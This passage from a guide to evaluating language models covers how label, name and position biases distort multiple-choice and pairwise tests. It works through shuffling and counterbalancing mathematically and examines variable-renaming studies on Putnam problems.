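Zhao then asked English readers questions such as which of two words sounded bigger. For 54 pairs on which the models had shown strong effects, the readers' choices matched the models' ratings 85.3% of the time. For all 220 contrasts, with the words drawn at random, they matched 65.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The second figure is a better guide to an invented name not selected for its effect.

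Readers judged each contrast in two pairs of words, and their choices in the two pairs correlated strongly (0.83). This suggests that the effect comes mainly from the letter rather than from the rest of the word or its resemblance to a real one. People who only heard the words, including native speakers of Spanish, Japanese, Mandarin and Arabic, also chose the predicted word more often than chance. How a speaker forms each sound predicted many of the associations. For example, vowels made with the tongue high in the mouth suggested small things.

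If an evaluator calls two bus services "Brin" and "Bron" and asks a model which would be faster, "Brin" may have a small advantage before the model reads anything about the services. The size of that advantage is unknown, because Zhao asked about the words themselves, not about things with those names.

Rare letters have associations. Readers who had to choose the spikier of two words picked the one with the rarer letter 81% of the time when one of the two letters was *z*, *q*, *j*, *x*, *k* or *v*. This matters for labels such as "Agent X" and "Agent Z". Nowak and colleagues, who tried marking every option in a test with an X, note that X often stands for a wrong answer or an unknown.

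### Symbols and random codes

Replacing letters with other symbols can leave the model preferring one of the new symbols. *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that LLaVA-v1.5-13B, an open model that reads images and text, favoured "A" whether the labels ran from A to D or from D to A. With the numbers 1 to 4, it favoured "1" in both orders. The preference followed the label when the order was reversed, so position can't explain it.

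In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told models to choose at random between equivalent shapes, Greek letters or random strings, and repeated each question 50 times. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the square every time. In another, it chose the Greek letter γ in 86% of trials, and xAI's Grok 4 Fast did so in 72%. When the labels were random strings, Claude chose "tag_9lifub" 84% of the time.

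Some of this may be position bias, because γ replaces C as the third of four labels, and most of the models also favoured C when all the options were blank. Still, the experiment shows that using a meaningless code isn't enough to make a model choose evenly among the options.

### Labels in front of model judges

In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, an essay for the Collective Intelligence Project, James Padolsey reports that eight models acting as judges chose "Response B" over "Response A" about 61% of the time. Abstract labels such as "ID_123" reduced the bias by 4 to 7 percentage points, which would lower the second response's share from 61% to between 54% and 57%. Some of the remaining bias is probably position bias, so Padolsey also recommends swapping the order of the responses.

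With the labels "(A)" and "(B)", instructing the judge to avoid position bias increased its preference for the second option by more than 5 points.

Labels that describe where a text came from can have much larger effects. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) had judges compare two summaries written by the same language model. Labelling one as written by a language model and the other as produced by traditional machine learning moved between 29% and 51% of the judges' probability towards the verdict the labels favoured. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that judges most often raised their scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's, regardless of its actual source.

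A filename can change the score a model gives a text. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked three recent models to rate the writing in four of his own texts from 0 to 10, 152 times under each of six filenames. On average, Gemini 4 Argon scored a text only 0.05 points lower when the filename identified it as from Chen rather than from Sergey. But the differences were larger for some texts and went in opposite directions. Under Chen's name, the model gave an economics exam answer 0.24 points more and a book excerpt 0.35 points less.

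Subtracting a name's average effect from every score would therefore adjust some scores in the wrong direction. In a second experiment with 90 texts written by language models, Popov estimated how much of the variation due to labels was the same for every text. The share was about 63% for Gemini 4 Argon and for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, but 18% for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

### Choosing a pool of names

Swapping one pair of names between the two items would cancel a name's effect if that effect were the same on every item. Popov's results show why an evaluator should also use more than one pair. A quick-sounding name may help an express bus more than a night bus, and the swap does not cancel this difference because it depends on how well the name fits the plan.

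Suppose this kind of fit typically shifts the result by 10 percentage points for any one pair of names. Repeating the same pair 25 times leaves the error at 10 points, while using 25 different pairs, each in both assignments, reduces it to about 10/√25 = 2 points, provided the errors from different pairs are unrelated. But if every name in the pool sounds quick, they may all shift the result towards the express bus, and drawing more of them won't remove that shift. The pool therefore needs names that differ in sound and style.

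The two names in each pair should be similar in length, familiarity and number of tokens. The number of tokens depends on the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) checked nearly half a million first names against 12 tokenizers. Common names were more likely to be a single token and long names less likely, but which names were single tokens varied substantially between tokenizers. Differences between demographic groups remained after the researchers adjusted for frequency and length. *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023) examined the number of tokens as a source of bias between first names, alongside race and gender, in older models such as GPT-2.

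Numbers, such as the food scientists' three-digit codes, can also bias the result. A model that prefers larger numbers may favour sample 812 over sample 147, so the evaluator still has to draw new codes or swap them.

Asking a language model to write the list is worse, because its names come from a narrow range. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories from 20 models. On average, a model's most common name went to more than a fifth of its named characters. Elara and Elias appeared often. Telling the models to avoid clichéd names made no significant difference. Banning each model's 20 most common names reduced the top name's share to 8%, but other names then became common, such as Hemlock in Google's Gemma. In the English stories, the ban also cut the share of names that appear in US birth records from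 52% to 20%.

A list without repeats can still have a pattern. Gemini's fictional city names came in themed runs, such as Springdale, Summerwind, Autumnwood and Winterfell. When Blumer and colleagues had the same model choose between cities, it favoured those named after ancient cities and myths over those named after medieval trades and chess. If an evaluator used the first half of such a list for one group of items and the second half for another, the two groups would have names with different themes.

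It is safer to have a program draw names from a long list that no language model wrote, such as census names or random strings, after removing well-known companies and people. Evaluators should record the names used in each trial so that they can later find any name with an unusually large effect.

Another check is to repeat the test with different types of label. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), a study of how a model weighs the short term against the long term, ran all its experiments with seven pairs of labels, including letters, Roman numerals, number words, and a circle and a square. Only the labels and the instruction on which label to answer with changed between prompts. A result that appears with all seven pairs is unlikely to come from a preference for one label.

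## How shuffling labels cancels a bias, and how to do it

Even when each item has the favoured label in half the trials, the average can differ from what an unbiased model would answer. A small mathematical model of a single choice shows when this happens and how large the difference can be.

### A model of one biased choice

Take the night bus service and the rush-hour plan again, and suppose the language model favours one of their two labels. Let *d* be its real preference for the night service and *b* its bias towards the label. Both are in *log-odds*, the logarithm of p/(1−p), because influences that multiply the odds simply add up on this scale. The probability that the model chooses the night service is

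σ(d + b) when the night service has the favoured label

σ(d − b) when the rush-hour plan has it

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which turns log-odds back into a probability.

If the model has no real preference, *d* is 0 and the two probabilities add up to 1, so shuffling gives an average of 50% however large the bias is. With *b* = 2, an evaluator who used only one assignment would have recorded 88.1% for the night service.

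Shuffling works less well when the model does have a preference. With *d* = 1, an unbiased model would choose the night service 73.1% of the time. The table shows how this figure changes as the label bias grows.

| Label bias *b* | Night service has the favoured label | Rush-hour plan has it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| 1 | 88.1% | 50.0% | 69.0% |
| 2 | 95.3% | 26.9% | 61.1% |
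| 3 | 98.2% | 11.9% | 55.1% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 1.8% | 50.8% |

At *b* = 5, the average looks like indifference, although the preference is the same in every row. The general formula is

average = 1/2 + sinh(d) / (2 [cosh(d) + cosh(b)])

where sinh(x) = (e^x − e^(−x))/2 and cosh(x) = (e^x + e^(−x))/2. The bias appears only as cosh(b), which is positive and has the same value for *b* and −*b*. It therefore makes no difference which label the model favours, and the average never ends up on the wrong side of 50%. But cosh(b) grows quickly with the size of the bias, and this pulls the average towards 50%. Shuffling removes the direction of a bias but can shrink a real preference until it is hard to detect.

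This matters most when an evaluator compares models. A model with *d* = 0.5 and no label bias chooses the night service 62.2% of the time. A model with *d* = 1 and *b* = 2 chooses it 61.1% of the time, even though its preference is twice as strong. Similarly, a strong letter bias in a hiring test could make a model look fairer between two candidates than it is.

The 61.1% figure is the right one for predicting how often users would get the night service if the labels in their prompts varied at random. An evaluator who wants to know what the model prefers apart from the labels needs *d* instead.

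### Averaging log-odds instead of percentages

To recover *d*, the evaluator converts the two rates to log-odds before averaging them, as PriDe does. In the example with *b* = 2, the rates of 95.3% and 26.9% correspond to log-odds of 3 and −1. Their average is 1, which converts back to 73.1%.

An evaluator who has only the answers, not the model's probabilities, must estimate each rate by counting, and when the bias is strong, few answers go against it. With *d* = 1, *b* = 5 and 50 trials per assignment, there is a 36% chance that all 100 answers follow the label. The two rates are then 100% and 0%, their log-odds are infinite, and the preference cannot be detected from the data.

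*Bits or permutations?* gives an example in which averaging probabilities identifies the right answer but counting votes does not. The researchers asked a version of Qwen3-0.6B, whose weights they had compressed to 4 bits, which items would be most useful at home during a power failure. It answered A in all four rotations of the options, so a vote would have been a four-way tie. Averaging each option's probability over the rotations put flashlights and batteries first with 38%, against 24% for the runner-up. The researchers chose the question because it shows this pattern. Across 1,200 questions, averaging raised the compressed model's accuracy from 35.1% to 47.8% and the uncompressed model's from 49.4% to 54.8%.

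The curve of the logistic function also distorts comparisons between groups of items. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) had three models accept or reject 30 research proposals in one prompt, and repeated this 200 times, each time in a new random order. The verdicts influenced each other. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of the proposals that directly followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. Li and Ding described this with a logistic model in which each proposal has a quality and the earlier verdicts raise or lower the log-odds. They tested it on 100 new batches, and 34 of 36 observed rates fell within its 95% prediction intervals.

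Li and Ding show that shuffling and averaging is enough to find the best proposal, because a better proposal always has a higher average acceptance rate. It can fail when comparing two groups of proposals. Suppose one group contains two proposals of quality 1, and another contains one of quality 3 and one of quality −1. Both groups have an average quality of 1, but the first has an acceptance rate of 73.1% and the second 61.1%. Running more trials measures this misleading difference more precisely but doesn't remove it. They recommend keeping the random order but fitting the logistic model to the individual verdicts and comparing the estimated qualities.

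### Ties and overridden preferences

A shuffled average of 50% can mean that the model is indifferent, or that it has a preference that the bias overrides. Changing the temperature helps to tell these apart. The model divides its scores by the temperature *T*, so the two probabilities become σ((d + b)/T) and σ((d − b)/T). If *d* is 0.2 and *b* is 1, the average at temperature 1 is 53.9%, close to the 55.0% of an unbiased model. At temperature 0.2, it is 50.8%. At temperature zero, the model always picks the favoured label, so the average is exactly 50%.

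*Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) uses this to sort preferences into three kinds. A preference is *robust* if the model makes the same choice in both orders at temperature 0. It is *fragile* if the choice at temperature 0 depends on the order, but the model chooses one option more often across both orders at temperature 1. The model is *indifferent* if it chooses the two options equally often at both temperatures.

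They asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B which of two paint colours was better for a child's room. Each model was given one pair of colours at each of four quality levels, making 12 cases. At temperature 0, the models picked the same position at least 98% of the time in every case. At temperature 1, eight of the 12 cases showed a statistically significant preference for one colour, and in three of these the odds of such a result by chance were below one in a million. So most of the apparent ties at temperature 0 were real preferences that the order had overridden.

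The 12 out of 12 result is weak evidence of how common this is, because the researchers deliberately chose pairs in which neither colour won consistently. The four cases without a significant result may not be true ties. Each had 100 answers at temperature 1, so one colour had to win about 60 of them to reach significance, and a 54% preference would usually have been missed.

Yin and colleagues conclude that randomising the order doesn't fully eliminate order effects, since averaging can give both options equal scores when the bias is strong. The model above leads to the same conclusion. Yin and colleagues' remedy is to ask many times at a higher temperature, but this is not always possible. According to *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, GPT-5.6 does not accept a temperature setting when customers use it through Amazon's Bedrock service.

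### Random draws or equal numbers

An evaluator with 100 trials can assign the labels by coin toss in each trial, or counterbalance them by giving each assignment exactly 50 trials. Both methods give the same result on average, but counterbalancing is more precise when there is a bias to cancel.

With *d* = 1 and *b* = 2, the standard error is about 4.9 percentage points for random assignment and 3.5 for counterbalancing. The difference comes from uneven coin tosses. In 100 tosses, the night service might easily get the favoured label 55 times instead of 50. Its rate is 68.4 points higher with that label, so the five extra trials raise its average by 3.4 points. Counterbalancing removes this source of error. Random assignment would need nearly 200 trials to be as precise. If the model had no label bias, both methods would have a standard error of 4.4 points.

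An evaluator who has recorded the labels can recover most of the loss afterwards. They calculate the rate for each label assignment and average the two rates with equal weight, instead of pooling all 100 answers, so a 55–45 split no longer favours either plan.

*CyclicJudge* (2026) studied tests that use several models as judges, and compared assigning the judges at random with cycling through them in turn. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, cycling reduced the variance of the scores by about 27% to 40% with five judgements per scenario. Cycling helps for the same statistical reason as balancing labels. If each judge has its own leaning, using each judge equally often cancels the leanings better than random assignment does.

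Repeating one arrangement cannot replace either method. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) forecast how often a model acting as judge would produce ties. Forecasts from a single order of presentation were off by 10.3 percentage points on average, regardless of the number of calls. Using both orders, the error fell from 2.8 points with 8 calls to 1.4 with 32.

### More than two options

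With *k* options there are *k*! possible orders: 6 for three options, 24 for four, 120 for five and 3,628,800 for ten. Using every order balances all aspects of the order, but with more than four or five options it requires too many prompts.

Cyclic shifts, the rotations that PriDe uses, need only *k* orders. For four options these are ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, where each letter now stands for the text of an option. They cancel a fixed preference for a position, but each option keeps mostly the same neighbours. B comes directly after A in three of the four orders and never directly before it. If an option looks better after a weak one, the shifts won't balance that effect.

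One way to vary which options follow each other is to add the reversed list. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, train models on the four shifts plus DCBA, but the fifth order leaves the positions slightly unbalanced. *MM-SystemOneBias* (2026), a test of models that read images and text, does better with four orders: ABCD, BDAC, DCBA and CADB. Each option appears once in each position and comes directly after every other option exactly once.

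Statisticians call this arrangement a Williams square, and one exists for every even number of options. Li and Ding show that it can find the best item more efficiently than random shuffling when the items are close in quality. It is particularly useful for long lists. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) offered 16 models a list of ten therapeutic frameworks for each of 15 case descriptions. It used ten orders of the list instead of all 3.6 million possible orders, and each model was given each of the ten three times per case.

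Balancing the positions doesn't remove every effect of order. *Bits or permutations?* averaged the probabilities over the four cyclic shifts of each question's options, and separately over the four shifts of the reversed list. If the models' answers had depended only on the content and a fixed preference for certain positions, the two averages should nearly always have agreed. They gave different answers to 19% of the questions for Qwen3-0.6B and 15% for Qwen3-1.7B, about half the rates for single orders (42% and 28%). The remaining disagreement suggests that these small models also respond to the sequence of the options.

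Combining the orders into one answer per question can also make a model look more reliable than it is. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* multiplied each option's probability in one order by its probability in the reverse order. This removed about a third of the cases where the answer changed with the order, partly because the model settled on the same wrong option. An evaluator who reports only the consistency of the combined answers would count the whole reduction as an improvement.

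### Separating letters from positions

All of these schemes keep the letters in the order A to D, so they can't separate label bias from position bias. In *PageRecall* (2026), a test of answering questions from scientific papers, the system chose D for 22 of 50 questions, although the correct answers were probably spread about evenly. The researchers then asked each question in three arrangements and took a majority vote. This corrected two answers on a development set, but D was the last option in all three arrangements, so they couldn't tell whether the system favoured the letter D or the last position.

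To find the cause, an evaluator has to test each option with every combination of letter and position, which takes four prompts for two options. Suppose the model's preference for the night service is *d* = 1, the letter A is worth *a* = 1.5 and the first position is worth *p* = 0.5.

| Night service | Rush-hour plan | Log-odds of the night service | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, labelled A | Second, labelled B | d + a + p = 3 | 95.3% |
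| First, labelled B | Second, labelled A | d − a + p = 0 | 50.0% |
| Second, labelled A | First, labelled B | d + a − p = 2 | 88.1% |
| Second, labelled B | First, labelled A | d − a − p = −1 | 26.9% |

Ordinary option shuffling uses only the first and last rows. These are the two rates from the earlier example, with the bias of 2 now split between the letter and the position. The evaluator can recover *d* from them, but they would be the same if the whole bias came from the letter. With all four rows, the evaluator can subtract the average log-odds when the night service is B from the average when it is A. The result is 2.5 − (−0.5) = 3, and half of this is *a*. The same comparison between first and second place gives *p*.

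The two biases may also point in opposite directions, as they seem to in the two Llama 2 models mentioned earlier. If A were worth 1.5 and the first position −1.5, the first and last rows would both show 73.1%, and the model would appear unbiased.

With more options, the easiest method is to draw the letters and positions independently. This produces lists such as "C, A, D, B", which are rare in training data and may affect models' answers in some other way. *MM-SystemOneBias* partly avoids this problem by keeping the options in place and replacing their letters with numbers, although it also tests a reversed set of letters.

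The tests can give very different results. After training a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters to ignore the order of options, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues changed only the labels, then only the order, then both. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons between two answers, the model made the same choice 79.0% of the time when only the labels changed, 45.5% when only the order changed and 58.3% when both did. On PreferenceBench, a similar test, the figures were 62.8%, 66.9% and 87.2%. The training had always changed labels and order together, so the model seems to have learned to handle that combination better than either change alone. A test using only the usual lettering would not have shown this difference.

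### What happens to guesses

A model still gets some of its guesses right after the labels are shuffled. Suppose it answers 60% of the questions on a four-option test correctly wherever the right option is placed, and picks A on all the others. It would score 100% if every correct answer were at A, and 60% if none were. With the correct answers spread evenly over the four letters, a quarter of its guesses are right and it scores 60% + 40% × 25% = 70%. A model that answers the same 60% correctly and guesses the rest without bias also scores 70%.

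At best, shuffling makes the reward for guessing the same for every model, so the evaluator can subtract it. If *s* is the score and *k* the number of options, the estimated share of questions the model answers without guessing is (s − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k). For a score of 0.70 with four options, that is (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75 = 60%. The formula assumes that each guess has a 1/k chance of being right. If the model can rule out some of the options, its guesses are better than chance and the estimate is too high.

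*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* shows how a biased guesser can score above chance on an unbalanced test. When Llama 3.1 8B was given only the answer options for the 8,128 legal questions, it chose A 92% of the time and scored 29.2%, because 29% of the correct answers were at A. Putting the correct option under each letter in turn removes this advantage. If a model's choices don't depend on the text, its accuracies for the four letters must add up to 100%, because each is the rate at which it picks that letter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was severely biased, scoring 12.2% when the correct answer was at A and 65.0% when it was at D. But its four accuracies added up to 143%, so it was also recognising some of the correct options by their wording.

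### Is random order insufficient?

*SCOPE* claims that random order does not fully eliminate selection bias and proposes to put the correct answers where the model is least likely to guess. It first sends the model a thousand prompts that ask it to choose between options made of random letters. If the model picks position *i* with probability *p_i*, SCOPE then places the correct answer there with a probability *q_i* proportional to 1/*p_i*. The chance that a pure guess is right, which *SCOPE* calls the lucky-rate, is

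Σ p_i q_i = n / Σ (1/p_j) ≤ 1/n

where *n* is the number of options.

The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't show that random order fails. If the correct answer is equally likely to be in every position, the lucky-rate is Σ *p_i* × 1/*n*, which equals 1/*n* for any bias. In SCOPE's results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the lucky-rate was 0.25 without the special placement, which is the rate for guessing among four options, and 0.004 with it.

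A rate of 0.004 makes comparisons between models less fair. The model that knows 60% of the answers and otherwise says "A" would score about 60.2%, because the correct answer would almost never be at A. A model with the same knowledge and no bias would still score 70%. SCOPE therefore penalises a model for having a bias, whereas random placement gives both models the same score. SCOPE could be a reasonable way to measure the effect of a bias, but not to compare what models know.

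*SCOPE* also reports that accuracy on MMLU collapsed when the researchers both removed the option labels and shuffled the order. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 67.6% to 23.8%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash from 84.9% to 25.5%. The paper interprets these scores as the models' true level of knowledge without lucky guesses. That is hard to believe, because Claude 3 Haiku still scored 64.6% when the options were only shuffled and 67.1% when the labels were only removed. It is more likely that the program compared the answers with the wrong options after shuffling, which would explain why all four models in the test scored close to 25%.

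A strong position bias can override what a model knows as well as what it prefers. When SCOPE moved the correct answers to the positions Claude 3 Haiku chose least often, the model's accuracy fell from 67.0% to 53.3%. Some of that loss came from lucky guesses that were no longer correct, but some may have come from questions the model would have answered correctly if the answer had been in a neutral position. Randomising the order averages over such losses but does not prevent them.

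### New labels for every question

An evaluator can draw one set of labels for the whole run or a new set for each question. Suppose one set of labels raises a model's accuracy by 4 points and another lowers it by 4. If the evaluator draws one set for the whole run, the score will be 4 points too high or too low. Drawing a new set for each of 400 questions cancels most of this error and leaves a typical error of 4/√400 = 0.2 points.

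Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-level Randomization*, develop this idea for labels, few-shot examples, task descriptions and prompt formats together. They start from the variance of a score averaged over *m* questions:

variance = v/m + (1 − 1/m) c

Here *v* is the average variance of the result on one question, and *c* is the average covariance between the results on two questions. Adding questions reduces the first term but not the second. When all the questions share the same labels and examples, their results tend to rise and fall together, making *c* larger. With separate draws, the correlation between questions fell from 0.46 to 0.12 on HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, and from 0.18 to 0.09 on WinoGrande, which tests working out what a pronoun refers to.

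To bring the standard deviation of the average score down to 2 percentage points, the researchers needed about 3 runs instead of 6.5. Some of this saving comes from varying several features of the prompt at once, rather than from drawing separately for each question, because the method that needed 6.5 runs varied only one feature. Li, Wu and colleagues treat the features as independent, although a particular format might help only with particular examples.

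Separate draws also make comparisons between models fairer, because a setting that suits one model may not suit another. When Llama 3 8B and Qwen2-72B were given the same few-shot examples, their scores were negatively correlated, so examples that helped one tended to hurt the other. To keep the comparison precise, the evaluator should give every model the same set of draws, as *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* did with its list of orders.

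### The procedure step by step

The following procedure works for any test in which a model chooses between labelled items.

1. **Write the prompt with blanks for the labels.** Fill in every blank from the same assignment, including those in the instructions and the few-shot examples.
2. **Plan the assignments.** For two items, give each assignment half of the trials for each question and shuffle the list, so that the labels don't alternate in a regular pattern. For more items, use cyclic shifts or a Williams square if there are enough trials, and random draws if there are not. To separate letters from positions, plan both independently.
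3. **Let a program make the draws.** Start its random number generator from a *seed*, a fixed number that makes it produce the same sequence again, and derive the seed from the number of the question and the trial. Don't ask a language model to choose at random. One model told Wang (2026), in *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context*, "I have no random number generator here", and gave the likelier answer instead.
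4. **Draw separately for each question,** and give the same draws to every model in the comparison.
5. **Start each trial from a fresh prompt** and save the complete reply.
6. **Translate the answer back.** If the model replies "B", look up which item was B in that trial, and compare items, never letters. Count unreadable replies and refusals for each label. If a model refuses more often when the night service is Plan A, leaving out the refusals brings the label effect back into the result.
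7. **Log the assignment, the seed and the exact prompt.** *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* also recorded a hash of its prompt template and of its set of cases. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, which changes if anyone edits the file.
8. **Report the results for each label as well as the pooled result.** A pooled rate of 61.1% fits an unbiased model with a weak preference and a heavily biased one with a strong preference. The separate rates of 95.3% and 26.9% show which it is. For tests with correct answers, *One Bias Score, Two Factors* recommends reporting accuracy together with the flip rate and the skew.
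9. **Run the whole test on meaningless content.** Give both plans the same text, or use random words as in NonsenseQA. The pooled result should be at chance, and the results for each label show the bias when there is nothing else to go on. Don't subtract this bias from the real results, because it may be different when the options mean something.
10. **Add some easy questions with known answers.** If the model gets these wrong only when the program shuffles the options, the translation in step 6 is probably broken. Meaningless questions can't reveal this fault, since the score on them is at chance either way.

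Wang's study illustrates most of these steps. It tested whether language models could organise themselves without communicating. In one experiment, 81 copies of a model were placed on a grid, and each had to choose one of three roles while seeing only the roles of its six neighbours. The goal was for no two neighbours to have the same role. The prompts called the roles A, B and C, so a general preference for the letter A could have produced or prevented order by itself.

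For every query, a program randomly chose one of the six ways to assign three letters to three roles, and a new order for listing the neighbours. This was necessary because models did not break ties evenly. In a simpler test, Wang asked them to choose at random between two equally good options, and their answers depended on the labels or never varied. With random letters, such a bias favours each role equally often, which corresponds to *d* = 0 in the model above.

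Wang then rebuilt every query from its seed and confirmed that the six assignments were about equally common and unrelated to the situation on the grid. Weighting the assignments equally changed the main results by at most 0.1 percentage points, so chance imbalances in the draws had almost no effect. This check can't show whether a letter bias weakened the models' preferences between roles, because reweighting would leave the weakening unchanged. Testing for that would require comparing results across the six assignments.

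## Renaming the variables in mathematical problems

Evaluators rename the variables in published mathematics problems to test whether a model's score depends on remembered wording. If a model solves the original but fails the renamed version, it may have been repeating a memorised solution, the new names may be harder to work with, or it may have solved the original by luck. The experiments below differ mainly in how well they separate these three explanations.

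### What a renaming preserves

Renaming variables one-for-one leaves the answer unchanged, because making the same replacements in every line of a solution to the old problem gives a solution to the new one. This works for a proof of any length, provided that no new name clashes with one already in use.

Logicians call renaming a bound variable α-conversion. *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) states that the function λ*x*.*M*, which takes *x* to the expression *M*, may become λ*y*.*M*[*x*:=*y*] if *y* is not free in *M*, meaning that *M* doesn't already use *y* for something defined elsewhere. For example, in the function that turns *x* into *x* + *y*, where *y* is a fixed number, renaming *x* to *z* changes nothing, but renaming it to *y* produces *y* + *y*, which doubles the input instead of adding a fixed number to it.

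Renaming can also go wrong when a variable looks like a word. In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, the largest study of renaming described here, Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) used a program to rename the parameter *a* to "coefalpha" in some partial solutions. The program also replaced the article "a", which produced the phrase "coefalpha randomly chosen point". Models asked to continue the text often restored the article and went back to the original variable names.

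A renamed problem can be equivalent to the original and still be harder for a model. The model has to link each name to its role when the problem introduces it, and keep that link throughout its working. Researchers call this *binding*. The letter *r* stands for a radius in many textbooks, so a model that loses track of the definition can still infer its meaning. If the problem calls the radius "monument", only the prompt supplies the link, and the everyday meaning of the word may interfere. Long or garbled names also take up more tokens, which lengthens the algebra.

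### The Putnam problems

Hao and colleagues collected all 1,051 problems set between 1938 and 2024 in the Putnam Competition, a difficult mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. Of these, 803 require a proof and 248 a calculation. They made four renamed versions of each problem and a fifth version with a different setting. Together with the originals, these form a set of 6,306 problems called PutnamGAP. OpenAI's o3 proposed the new names, and a program rejected any that already occurred in the problem. Mathematical constants such as π kept their names.

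Their main example is a problem from 1938 about a buoy made of a cylinder and two equal cones, each as high as the cylinder. The task is to find the shape with the greatest volume for a given surface area. If the cylinder has radius *r* and height *h*, its volume is π*r*²*h* and each cone adds a third of that, so *V* = (5/3)π*r*²*h*. Using the fixed surface area *S* to eliminate *h* and setting the derivative of *V* to zero gives *h*/*r* = 2√5/5, or about 0.89.

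| Kind of name | Radius *r* | Height *h* | Volume *V* | Surface area *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | radius | altitude | volume | surfacearea |
| Unrelated | monument | daybreak | calendar | landscape |
| Misleading | perimeterlength | depthvalue | surfacearea | corevolume |
| Garbled | qzxwvtnp | yrklsfhd | mnbvcxza | asdfghjk |

With the misleading names, a solver has to maximise a volume called "surfacearea" while keeping a surface area called "corevolume" fixed, and the ratio is still 0.89.

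This example doesn't test renaming, though, because the question describes the buoy entirely in words and the symbols appear only in the reference solution. A model therefore receives the same question in the original and in all four renamed versions. If its results differ, the cause must be chance or the grading, since the grader compares each answer with a renamed solution. Including such problems makes the measured effect of renaming smaller than it is on problems whose names did change. They could also serve as a control, because they show how often results change when the question stays the same.

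### A small loss in the total score

Hao and colleagues tested 18 models once on each version, ranging from GPT-4o mini to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows the percentage of problems that three of the models solved and the average change across all 18, in percentage points.

| Version | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.4 | 51.5 | 26.5 | |
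| Descriptive names | 75.2 | 52.8 | 23.0 | −0.8 |
| Unrelated names | 74.3 | 47.6 | 22.2 | −2.7 |
| Misleading names | 72.8 | 49.5 | 21.7 | −2.9 |
| Garbled names | 72.9 | 46.8 | 21.4 | −3.2 |
| Different setting | 63.5 | 38.6 | 13.8 | −10.0 |

All 18 models scored lower both with misleading names and with garbled ones, so the effect, though small, is unlikely to be chance. Hao and colleagues report a median loss of 2.1 points for the most harmful kind of renaming and 10.3 points for the different setting. The medians calculated from their results for individual models are somewhat larger, at about 3 and 12 points.

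Replacing *r* with "radius" changes the text as much as replacing it with "monument", but descriptive names lowered the models' scores by less than a point on average. This suggests that memorised wording isn't the main explanation. Most of the loss seems to come from names being hard to use rather than new. A familiar word might still help a model recall a solution, so the comparison doesn't rule out memory entirely.

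On easier problems, the effect of renaming is clearer because a strong model's answers vary less. Hao and colleagues also tested one model on ALG514, a set of algebra word problems, where its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 89.3% with garbled names. It failed 35 problems it had previously solved and solved 13 it had previously failed. If the names made no difference, these two kinds of change would be about equally common, and a split this uneven would occur only about twice in a thousand tests.

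DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a newer model, was tested on a sample of 100 Putnam problems. Its score fell by 11.8 points when the variables had garbled names and by 23.7 points when the problems had a different setting, so newer models are not necessarily less sensitive to these changes. Its score fell by 3.5 to 8.1 points with the other three kinds of name, but these drops were too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size.

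### Why 40% of solved problems can go missing

Hao and colleagues also report a much more alarming figure. For each model, they calculated

loss rate = *b* / (*b* + *s*)

where *b* is the number of problems the model solved in the original but missed in the new version, and *s* is the number it solved in both. The median was 40% for renaming and 70% for the different setting.

A model can miss 40% of the problems it had solved and still lose only 3 points overall, because it also solves problems it had missed. The formula doesn't count these gains. With garbled names, the loss rate for all models together was 35.7%. The models solved about 28% of the original problems on average, so the losses came to roughly 10% of all problems. Their scores fell by only about 3 points, so they must have also solved about 7% of all problems that they had originally missed. We would expect changes in both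 directions if most of them were due to chance.

Chance alone can produce the 40%. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving each problem, whatever the variables are called. If it tries them all twice, it will on average miss 40% of the problems it solved the first time. An evaluator therefore has to run the original problems twice, as Ku did with the LSAT, and subtract the loss rate between those two runs from the loss rate after renaming.

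The main PutnamGAP test has no such repeat. Hao and colleagues ran another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, three times on a sample of problems, but only on the original version and the version with a different setting. It solved 43.7%, 43.7% and 40.2% of the originals. These totals are stable, but they don't show how many individual answers changed between runs.

Another of their experiments gives indirect evidence. For each of four models, they took problems it had solved in their original form but missed after renaming, and gave it the renamed versions again. The models solved about 24% on this second attempt, so at least that share of the losses was not permanent. The remaining losses are ambiguous, because the new names may have made those problems harder, or the model may have solved the original by luck and had a poor chance with any names.

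The grading probably adds to the variation. The grader was instructed to fail any proof with an unjustified step, so a nearly complete proof could pass in one run and fail in the next. The loss rate after renaming was 40% for proofs and 24% for calculations.

Some models also stopped writing full solutions. Of the problems that Claude Opus 4 solved with the original names but failed with misleading ones, 63% had answers that were shorter than 200 characters or less than a quarter of the length of its original solution. These short answers are a reaction to the strange names, but they don't show that the model confused one variable with another.

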